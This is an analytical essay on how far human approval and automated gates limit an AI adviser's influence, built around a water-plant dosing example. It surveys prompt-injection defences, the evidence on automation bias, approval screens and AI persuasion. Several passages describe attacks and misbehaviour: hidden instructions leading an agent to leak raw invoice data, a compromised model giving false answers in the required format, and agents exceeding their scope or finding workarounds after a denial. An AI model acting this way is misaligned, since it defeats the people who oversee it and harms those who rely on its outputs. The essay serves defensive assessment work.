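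For tiering, the planner's program is an AI output, so the assessor has to treat all of it as tainted, including its choice of steps. CaMeL is still useful because it turns part of the model's hidden reasoning into code that a tracker can follow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even restricted Python makes such analysis hard. For example, errors can redirect a program in ways that are hard to predict, which prevents strong guarantees about information flow.

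In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) raise a different problem, which is that the agent's own model has to write the program. They tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had no more than 12 billion parameters. Very few attacks succeeded, but eight of the models failed to produce a runnable program in more than 15% of runs, and the worst failed in 68%. CaMeL's designers had larger models in mind, so these failures are not a fair guide to how it would perform with a leading model today.

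CapLite, their alternative, does not let the model write the security rules. The model sees the user's request and commits to a list of write actions, such as payments or messages, before it reads any data. Ordinary code then checks each write. Every value that determines whom or what the action affects, such as a recipient, amount or destination, must appear in the user's request or be confirmed by the user. This guarantees that hidden instructions cannot add a write or redirect one to a value the user did not state.

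The table gives averages across the 15 models, with task success measured when nobody was attacking:

| Defence | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Tasks completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CapLite adds little overhead and is completely secure on this benchmark, but it completes fewer than half as many tasks as an undefended agent. In 43% of its failures, the plan left out a write operation that the task needed. A plan fixed in advance also cannot repeat a step for each record found or choose a step based on a record's contents.

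All of these results come from AgentDojo, and the attack count excludes attacks that aim only to put a sentence in the agent's final answer, which CapLite does not defend against. CapLite also does not constrain message text, dates or times. Hidden instructions can also make it drop a write, and because one refused write stops all later ones, a task may end half finished. For example, an agent could stop after closing one valve and before opening another.

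Even so, part of CapLite's guarantee covers the model's own mistakes, which is rare among these tools. The model can request only a dose that appears in the operator's instruction. If an operator types "lower the dose from 2.4 to 1.8", the model might wrongly request 2.4, but it cannot request 18. It still influences the pump, which rules out the lowest tier.

If a value appears only in a file or a tool's result, CapLite prompts the user to confirm it. Xu, Liu and Nakayama left these requests unanswered in their tests and counted the tasks as failures. At a plant, an operator would answer the requests, and each "yes" would let the pump act on a number the operator had not supplied.

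## Deciding which checks may release an output

The adviser is useful only if it can change doses, so the assessor has to decide which checks may release its outputs and under what conditions.

Developers who track information flow have long argued that they can focus their review on the places where a program deliberately makes an exception to its rules. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives a computer-verified proof of a version of this claim for a small programming language. If a program passes the paper's checker, any attack on it is equivalent to one by a weaker attacker who can act only at the exceptions. The result holds only because the checker tracks every other flow, so an assessor who has not mapped the other paths cannot rely on reviewing only the checks that release outputs.

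### Releasing secrets and trusting data

Security researchers distinguish two kinds of exception. Declassification sends secret data somewhere it normally may not go, as when a company publishes its average salary. Endorsement treats data as more trustworthy than the sources that influenced it, as when a bank acts on a form that a stranger filled in.

Endorsement is the closer match for tiering because the adviser's recommended dose is rarely secret but may be wrong. Endorsing the dose changes only its label, so approving a mistaken 30 milligrams per litre does not correct it.

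Endorsement is also harder to check than secrecy, because a gate that protects secrets can compare an output with a list of them. To protect a pump, a gate needs criteria for a good dose, and the engineers need the adviser because they can't specify those criteria completely.

### Four questions for any gate

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort release policies by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A policy that covers only one of these can fail on another. In their example, a shop may log up to four digits of a credit card number per purchase. The policy limits how many digits the shop reveals but not who picks them, so an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number.

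They wrote the questions for secrets and discuss endorsement only briefly, but the questions apply to endorsement too. One of their examples, trusting data only after verifying a digital signature, answers "when". For an AI output, this check achieves little on its own, because a signature proves that the recommendation came from the adviser, which was not in doubt.

The table applies the questions to three gates that the water plant might use:

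| Question | Form with four choices | Rule-based limiter | Second model as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets through? | Hold, raise by 0.1, lower by 0.1, or call the operator | Any dose between the stored minimum and maximum | Anything the checker accepts |
| Who decides? | Engineers write the choices and the adviser picks one | Whoever can change the stored limits | The checker, and whoever supplies what it reads |
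| Where? | In the program that turns a choice into a dose | Just before the pump | Wherever the software calls the checker |
| When? | Each time the adviser submits the form | On every request | Each time the checker answers "safe" |

The form is the most restrictive check. Garby and colleagues point out that someone who controls a choice among *n* options can pass on at most log₂ *n* bits, which is two bits for four options. But a compromised model can still return a false answer in exactly the required format, as Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) note in *APPA*. An assessor should therefore assume that the adviser will pick the most harmful option when it would do the most damage.

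The form also has the credit card problem. One increase of 0.1 is harmless, but 15 of them raise the dose from 1.5 to 3.0. The engineers can fix this by limiting how often the adviser may submit the form, or how much the dose may change in a day.

A text box for the adviser's reasons would again let a wider range of outputs through if anything downstream acted on the text. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which trusted code may release narrow values, such as a file path or one of a fixed set of options, after checking them against policy. Long explanations remain ordinary data and gain no authority.

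The limiter is well placed because every path to the pump runs through it, but it will pass a dose of 2.9 when the water needs 1.5. Engineers could narrow the range of doses it allows by making the maximum depend on a flow meter that the adviser cannot affect. The second model could in principle check whether 2.9 suits today's water, but its rules are the hardest to state, and its answer depends on the text it receives.

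Sabelfeld and Sands also propose that a permitted release should never hide a forbidden one. If an operator approves a dose change, and the same message also raises the maximum dose, the approval covers only the dose change.

### When the system under review influences the decision

In 2001 Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed a condition called robust declassification. An attacker who interferes with a system should learn no more than one who only watches it. Kanniwadi and Myers illustrate a violation with one line of code:

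p = u × s

Here s is secret, everyone can see p, and the attacker can change u. If u starts at zero, someone who only watches p sees zero and learns nothing. An attacker who sets u to 1 can read the secret from p.

Sabelfeld and Sands suggest a similar condition for trust, which they call robust endorsement, under which untrusted data should not influence the decision to endorse data. Read strictly, this would rule out every gate that inspects an output, since the limiter's response to a request depends on the request. A workable version for tiering would let a gate judge the AI output but would not let the AI system influence the standard, the other evidence or whether the check happens.

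The plant's limiter fails if the adviser's account can write to the database that holds the dose limits, because the adviser could then change the limits its outputs are checked against. The agent that Garby and colleagues tested on banking tasks fails because its model decides which untrusted values skip the check. The model endorses these values in a plan that it writes before reading any outside data, so an outsider can't add endorsements.

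Robustness, like intransitive noninterference, does not specify what a gate must stop. Sabelfeld and Sands observe that robust declassification allows any leak that the attacker cannot affect.

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes another way to get past a check. In a sealed-bid auction, Alice and Bob each send a bid to an auctioneer they trust. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but a badly labelled program lets him submit "Alice's bid plus one". The auctioneer endorses this bid as if Bob had chosen it himself, and Bob wins. The same flaw lets faulty software pass a password check by supplying the stored password as its guess.

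Their remedy, transparent endorsement, allows a program to endorse a value only if whoever supplied the value could have read the information in it. They call the combination of this rule and robust declassification nonmalleable information flow.

The auction has a close parallel in the plant. Suppose a gate accepts the adviser's dose only if it is within 0.1 of a dose that a separate program calculates. Agreement is good evidence that the dose is right as long as the two calculations are independent. If the adviser copies the program's answer, the two will agree even when the program is wrong. The plant should therefore keep the program's answer from the adviser until the adviser has committed to a dose.

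### When the AI system writes the reviewer's summary

Many approval screens fail to meet the condition on evidence. Suppose the adviser recommends raising the dose to 2.8 and also writes the summary that the operator reads before approving it. The summary reports that chlorine has been low since midnight but omits that a technician found the chlorine sensor faulty at six. The operator has full authority to refuse, but the only evidence for the decision comes from the system under review.

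An assessor can test for this by changing only the summary while keeping the recommendation and the plant's readings the same. If operators approve the recommendation after reading one summary and refuse it after reading another, the adviser is influencing the release decision as well as making the recommendation.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a related requirement for AI agents, called judgment integrity. An agent's decision should depend only on content relevant to its task, so self-promotion in a submitted paper should not sway an agent reviewing it. This is too weak for the operator's case. A decision that changes because the adviser left out the sensor fault still meets the requirement, since the fault is relevant to the task.

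A better remedy is for ordinary code to fill the approval screen with readings and maintenance records that the adviser cannot edit. The operator can still see the adviser's explanation, labelled as the adviser's. The adviser should also have no influence over which recommendations count as routine and skip review.

### A precedent from commerce

Businesses faced a similar problem long before AI. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that commercial computer security was mainly about preventing fraud and error, while military security was mainly about secrecy. In their model, people may change important records only through procedures that someone has certified to keep the records valid, and each person may run only certain procedures on certain records.

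Untrusted input, such as what a clerk types, enters through a procedure that must either turn it into valid data or reject it. The certifier must show that the procedure does this for every possible input. Whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it.

The limiter can meet this standard because engineers can prove that the value it sends never exceeds the maximum, whatever input it receives, even a negative number or no number at all. Nobody can establish what verdict a language model would give on every possible text, so a language model used as a checker cannot meet the standard.

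Clark and Wilson also relied on separation of duty. Buying something involves authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising payment. If different people do these jobs, one dishonest employee cannot easily pay for goods that never arrived. Similarly, an AI system that proposes an action should not also produce the record that justifies it. An agent that drafts a payment should not also confirm the delivery, and the adviser should not be the operator's only source of information on the state of the water.

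### Permission for one exact action

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that stands between AI agents and the files, networks and tools they use. When an agent tries to send sensitive data to a destination that is allowed only conditionally, a person can grant a release for that one action. The release specifies the exact content, destination and sources, and has a deadline. The agent cannot reuse it or pass it on.

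If a crash leaves it unclear whether the action happened, the system marks the release as used and does not retry automatically. At a plant, for example, repeating a command after a lost connection could add the same chemical twice.

Zhang's one-time release covers only secrecy. An action can also require a minimum level of trust in the data behind it, and the release cannot waive that requirement. Raising the trust level of stored data takes a separate administrative permission. A plant could still use the one-time form for endorsement, so that an operator's approval applied only to a dose of 1.8 milligrams per litre, at one pump, until 10:05. The adviser could not then use that approval for a dose of 2.4 milligrams per litre or for the same dose the next day.

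Zhang's design also restricts what a learned classifier may do. The classifier can prompt a human review or block certain automatic approvals, but it cannot supply a missing permission. Its mistakes therefore tend to cause delay rather than unauthorised action, though delay is dangerous when the blocked action is a shutdown. In Zhang's main evaluation, all 33 tasks succeeded, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals. Zhang says these results describe the tested configuration and do not estimate how often the system would fail elsewhere.

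### A model as release checker

FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, gives a model more authority. FlowSeal protects private records held by a personal assistant. Ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, the code sends the proposed message and the relevant private records to a separate model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model never receives the conversation in which an attacker may have misled the assistant.

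Across eight kinds of attack, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked. The table shows what happened under one of them, in which the attacker asks the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document:

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Checker replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
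| No compulsory interception | 28.4% | 81.2% |

The last row shows how much the "where" question matters. The assistant could still ask for a check, but nothing forced it to, and leaks rose from 0.5% to 28.4%. In the "always block" row, some items leaked even though the checker approved nothing for unknown recipients, so the checker's mistakes cannot account for every recorded leak. A language model scored the leaks and may have misjudged a few.

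The checker's main weakness is that it can miss paraphrases, such as a sensitive fact reworded inside a longer sentence. It also blocks some harmless messages that merely mention a protected record.

These rates do not apply to a checker that judges doses. FlowSeal's checker receives the private records and only has to decide whether the message reveals them. A dosing checker would have to decide whether an action is right, which would require reliable readings from a source other than the adviser. The adviser could also influence the checker's verdict through persuasive wording, unless the checker received only the proposed dose as a number and the plant's own readings.

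*Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) tests how such a checker's errors in judging an answer carry through an approval step when the previous version of the answer is available as a fallback. Tying an approval to the exact text it covers cannot help if the checker misjudged that text. Falling back to an earlier version suits published answers better than chlorine doses, because the water may have changed since the last dose was set.

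### Recovering after a blocked action

Kravchenko and colleagues built APPA to give an agent legitimate ways to continue after taint rules block an action. The agent may be able to complete a missing earlier step, pass the data through an approved cleaning program, or get a ruling on that one action.

A fixed rule, a person or another model can decide whether to release an output. Each may approve only what the system's owners have authorised it to approve, and its decision does not change the labels on the data. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that when an action fails a check because its data is not trusted enough, the agent cannot make it pass by reading more, even if it finds a document that seems to grant permission.

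An agent can also read untrusted material in a temporary branch, a copy of its conversation that the system later discards. The branch may return only an answer in a fixed form, such as a number within set limits. The owners have to decide explicitly whether to trust that answer.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two benchmarks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks, depending on the model, benchmark and prompt. Without enforcement, attacks on the same kind of agent succeeded in 30% to 40% of runs on the benchmark of corporate work, which shows that the attacks could work. Recovery accounted for much of the task completion. One model completed 88% of the corporate tasks with APPA, 56.5% without branches and 35% without the suggested ways to continue, and no attack succeeded in any of these versions.

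The 1,320 runs reuse only 44 task designs, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of attack. The guarantee is also narrower than noninterference. It ensures that someone with authority approved each exception and that a log records it, but the approver may have been wrong. The log is valuable to an assessor because it lists each time untrusted data moved an actuator.

### Proposed but never executed

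*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) offers a simpler rule, under which a component able to fabricate may influence which action a system proposes but never which action it executes. Wu led a system at Apple that answered sales questions for about two years, and the rule extends a principle from that system. A language model helped work out what the user was asking, but ordinary code matched the question to one of a few thousand templates and calculated the answer. The user confirmed the question before the code looked anything up. Wu describes the extended rule as a hypothesis and has not built a version of the system that takes actions.

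Taken literally, the rule fails as soon as a person ever accepts a new proposal. Let y be the dose the adviser proposes and d the dose the pump will deliver if the operator refuses. The dose that the pump delivers is

A(y) = y if the operator confirms y, and d otherwise

Suppose the operator would confirm some y that differs from d. If the adviser proposes y, the pump delivers y. If the adviser proposes d instead, the pump delivers d whatever the operator answers. Only the AI output differs between the two cases, so that output has influenced the pump. The rule can hold only if the operator rejects every change, and then the adviser has no effect on what the pump delivers.

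A weaker rule can still hold when a person confirms actions. Whenever a person confirms the same action under the same conditions, the system must do the same thing, whatever else the model has written. This prevents the model from changing an amount after the person confirms it or adding a step that nobody saw. Wu similarly requires that each confirmed request lead to exactly one effect and that the system refuse requests it does not support. Engineers can test the weaker rule by holding the confirmed action fixed and varying the model's other text.

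The wording of the confirmation also matters. Wu acknowledges that people may agree carelessly or without understanding what they are agreeing to. For a financial figure, he considers a confirmation that omits the accounting basis worse than none, because it gives false assurance. "Apply the recommended dose?" has a similar fault because it leaves out the dose. Fixed code could instead display "Raise chlorine from 1.5 to 2.8 milligrams per litre until 11:00", with the latest sensor readings beside it.

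Even a clear confirmation limits the adviser's influence only when the operator sometimes refuses.

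## Testing whether a human decision stops an output's influence

An assessor can test how often people refuse bad recommendations by giving comparable reviewers the same case, varying only what the AI system tells them, and measuring how often their decisions change. This experiment makes the same comparison of two runs that defines noninterference, with a person as the component under test. Because people vary, the assessor needs many decisions rather than one matched pair.

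### A worked example

Suppose 300 operators from similar plants all see readings that call for a chlorine dose of 1.5 milligrams per litre. The assessor divides them at random into three groups:

| Group | Adviser recommends | Operators who enter a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | Nothing | 10 of 100 |
| Correct advice | 1.5 | 4 of 100 |
| Wrong advice | 2.8 | 35 of 100 |

Operators err in 10 of every 100 cases without advice and in 35 of every 100 with wrong advice. About 10 of those 35 errors would probably have happened anyway, so the adviser accounts for the other 25. The limiter does not catch a dose of 2.8 because its maximum is 3.

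The difference of 25 percentage points keeps the adviser out of the lowest tier, because its output clearly changes what the pump delivers. In the higher tiers, the operators' decisions still lower the risk estimate. They entered the right dose 65 times in 100 despite the bad advice, so in the formula N × p × g, the share of harmful outputs that get past this gate is at most about 0.35 rather than 1.

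The adviser may still make the water safer overall. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, operators with the adviser make errors in 0.99 × 4% + 0.01 × 35% ≈ 4.3% of cases, less than half the rate without it. That is a good reason to use the adviser, but it doesn't justify a lower tier, because a faulty update could make every recommendation wrong at once and raise the error rate to 35%.

With 100 operators in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point difference runs from about 14 to 36 points. Even if none of 100 operators followed a wrong recommendation, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by a standard rule of thumb. At that rate, operators at a plant that receives 88 wrong recommendations a year would follow two or three of them on average.

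An output can also influence operators without changing their total number of errors. For example, a strange recommendation might mislead some operators and prompt others to check the readings more carefully. The assessor should therefore compare the doses operators enter as well as the number of mistakes they make. The wrong outputs in the test should include omissions, such as a summary that leaves out a faulty sensor.

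### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has some of the most direct evidence on automation bias, because researchers can safely give doctors wrong advice about invented patients. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted for three of the cases.

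The physicians were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group where half the recommendations were wrong, a difference of 18.3 points after statistical adjustment. Because the second group also received sound recommendations, the effect of each wrong one was probably larger than this average. The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better alone. It does show that the content of the advice changed their diagnoses, so leaving the decision to physicians did not stop the advice's influence.

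A well-known experiment from 2023 found even larger effects. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

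| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still lost 37 points. The figures do not apply directly to hospitals because the AI was simulated and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong.

A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals also included a baseline without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice lowered accuracy well below that baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely.

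The material shown with a wrong answer can make that answer harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answers with sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases.

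In those 48 cases, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 where they judged that no source supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign physicians to them at random, so the sources may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still large enough that an assessor should test operators with wrong recommendations that come with plausible evidence, as well as with obvious mistakes.

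Other trials have found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists assessed lung samples with and without AI. They harmfully adopted a wrong prediction in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). That rate is low partly because the model made only 120 wrong predictions, of which the pathologists harmfully adopted one in ten. In the formula, 0.2% is roughly p × g and 10% is closer to g. An assessor needs the 10% figure, because p may rise when someone changes the model.

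*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary medical practice. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not, and the classifier did little better than chance. This is good evidence that doctors were not just copying the chatbot's text. The result does not measure how doctors would respond to wrong advice, because correct advice that matches a doctor's own view would not change the notes.

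### People who approve an agent's actions

Responding to an agent's approval prompts requires a different kind of judgment. The reviewer has to notice that an action is wrong, often without having worked on the task.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

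Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests like this, half of them unsafe, on one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

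Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last rearrangement may have helped too, but Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that it made no difference. Even with the best screen, reviewers let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The rate could be higher at work, where unsafe requests are rare and reviewers have less reason to expect one.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these out-of-scope actions. Another group first set standing rules for spending, messages, deletion and private data, choosing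 "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions that the assistant asked about.

Exceeding a request isn't always harmful. In the group that had to approve each action, 88% let the assistant make a low-risk call to the airport to confirm a flight, but 35% also let it read private messages. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control, even though those with standing rules blocked the least. Assessors should therefore not rely on reviewers' own opinions of how well they review.

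Confidence was a poor guide in programming as well. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily identified faults that made the automatic checks fail but often missed faults that passed them, while remaining highly confident. At the water plant, an operator might similarly catch a recommendation that triggers an alarm and miss one that keeps every reading just inside its normal range.

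Frequent prompts wear reviewers down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging users' files. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. It also notes that agents look for another way to finish a task after someone denies a request. A test should therefore record whether the harmful action eventually happens, as well as whether the reviewer refuses it the first time.

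*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking reviewers more often can make the outcome less safe. In an invented example, an agent makes 200 requests a day, ten of them harmful. If a filter sends the reviewer only 20 requests, including eight of the harmful ones, the reviewer might refuse 90% of those eight, or about seven. If the reviewer has to judge all 200, fatigue might cut the refusal rate for harmful requests to 40%, so the reviewer would stop only four. An assessor who tests reviewers for 20 minutes should not assume they will perform as well at the end of a shift.

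A high approval rate doesn't always mean that supervision has failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They may have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. A test of their supervision therefore has to let them interrupt the agent.

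### Influence where nobody is reviewing

The adviser's draft report may affect the next dose even though the supervisor who reads it is not approving anything. The closest evidence for this kind of influence comes from experiments on persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. On a 0–100 scale, AI systems shifted opinions on British policy by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. The AI had no access to anyone's money, but it influenced how much people chose to give.

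The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. When the researchers limited the AI to human-length messages sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months there was no detectable effect on new donations. This is only partly reassuring for tiering, because a persuaded person may act at once, and returning to their earlier opinion does not undo a payment or an overdose.

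These conversations were openly persuasive, and the participants had agreed to take part in them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific proposal had moved by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. A broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. By comparison, one openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

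This is partly because the chatbot had few opportunities. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered an argument. But rarity does not explain everything, because people whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else may have little effect. Even this restrained persuasion led users to rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to keep using it.

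Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared outside them. For an assessor, the lesson is to measure both how often an output reaches someone and how much it changes their decision. A general chatbot in the plant's office may rarely discuss chlorine, but the operator sees a chlorine recommendation before every dose, so the weak effect of covert political persuasion is little reassurance about the operator's decisions. Small effects can also matter when they reach many people. Velez and colleagues point out that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

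### When a score counts as the decision

European judges have faced much the same question about credit scores. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, scores how likely someone is to repay a debt, and a bank then decides whether to lend. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

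The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to start, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice also worried that counting only the bank's step would leave a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would escape the rule and the bank usually could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

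German courts have since disagreed about how much influence a claimant must prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that the regional court in Leipzig considered an abstract risk of decisive influence to be enough, and prohibited SCHUFA from automatically calculating and passing on the claimant's scores. Other regional courts have also ruled against the agency. IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man whose score had kept him from renting a home or buying insurance.

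Higher regional courts have required more. OLG Nürnberg's order *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) requires the claimant to show that a particular decision depended decisively on the score, not merely that the score could have influenced it. OLG München's order *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025) adds that a score has no legal effect on anyone until a third party learns of it.

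The original claimant's case has also continued. She complained to the data protection authority in Hesse in 2018, and in 2020 it refused to act against SCHUFA. PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a court has since sided with her on her right to an explanation. Soon after the 2023 judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority said the same reasoning could apply to AI that pre-sorts job applications. The law may change again, because the European Commission proposed new rules on automated decisions in November 2025. Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* describes the scoring method SCHUFA introduced in March 2026, but a better formula does not determine how heavily a bank relies on the score.

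The courts' disagreement is roughly about whether it is enough to show that an output could influence a decision, or whether that influence must be tested. For the lowest tier, an assessor should side with Leipzig, because a system belongs there only if its output cannot influence the decision. Nuremberg's demand for proof is more useful in the higher tiers, but there the developer should have to prove that reviewers stop bad outputs. A borrower can seldom find out how a bank weighs a score, whereas a developer or bank can test this by giving loan officers applications that are identical except for the score. If the officers approved 80% of the applications with high scores and 15% of those with low scores, the score would change the approval rate by 65 percentage points, even though a person made each decision.

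### What makes review more effective

Reviewers resist bad outputs best when they have evidence that the AI system did not supply. The most informative screen that Hossain and colleagues tested showed a separate monitor's record of what the agent had done, rather than the agent's own account. But their monitor missed some violations, detecting 89.2% of the 120 in their test, and a reviewer who trusts a monitor may be less likely to notice what it misses. They also cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but increased their false confidence.

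Explanations from the AI itself are less dependable. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions for doctors, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Reviewers who decide before seeing the advice have their own answer to compare it with. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI, for example by having them answer first or wait for the advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although people liked the most effective ones least. The physicians in the dermatology study also answered first, but they still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when the assistant disagreed. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in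 which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Deciding first therefore helps, but it isn't enough to stop the advice from influencing the decision. An assessor can also use the recorded first answers to see what reviewers would have done without the advice.

Careful checking takes time, but reviewers who have enough time can still miss errors. The people who approved the fewest unsafe requests took twice as long as those who approved the most, but they also had more to read, so the extra time may not be why they did better. The physicians in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case and still followed wrong advice. The persuasion experiments suggest that limiting how much text the AI can show the reviewer may also help.

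Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, which the experiments barely test because a volunteer can click "deny" without annoying a manager or delaying a shipment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody review an output if they benefit from its approval, because they would have a reason not to intervene. An assessor can also check the plant's records to see whether operators have ever refused a recommendation when refusing was expensive, and what happened to those who did.

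### The risk that oversight legitimises a bad system

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that requiring it anyway can make matters worse. The human reviewer gives officials and the public a false sense of security, so an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm that it might otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

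If untested approval could lower a system's tier, an operator's signature would lower the adviser's tier, and the adviser would then get less testing. The operator would be blamed for an overdose even though the plant never checked whether operators could prevent one.

Green still supports human oversight of algorithms, but he proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. His pessimism about reviewers may be too general, since the pathologists harmfully adopted only a tenth of the wrong predictions they saw. But those results come from pathologists using one particular system, so a water plant cannot rely on them and has to test its own operators, with its own screens and workload.

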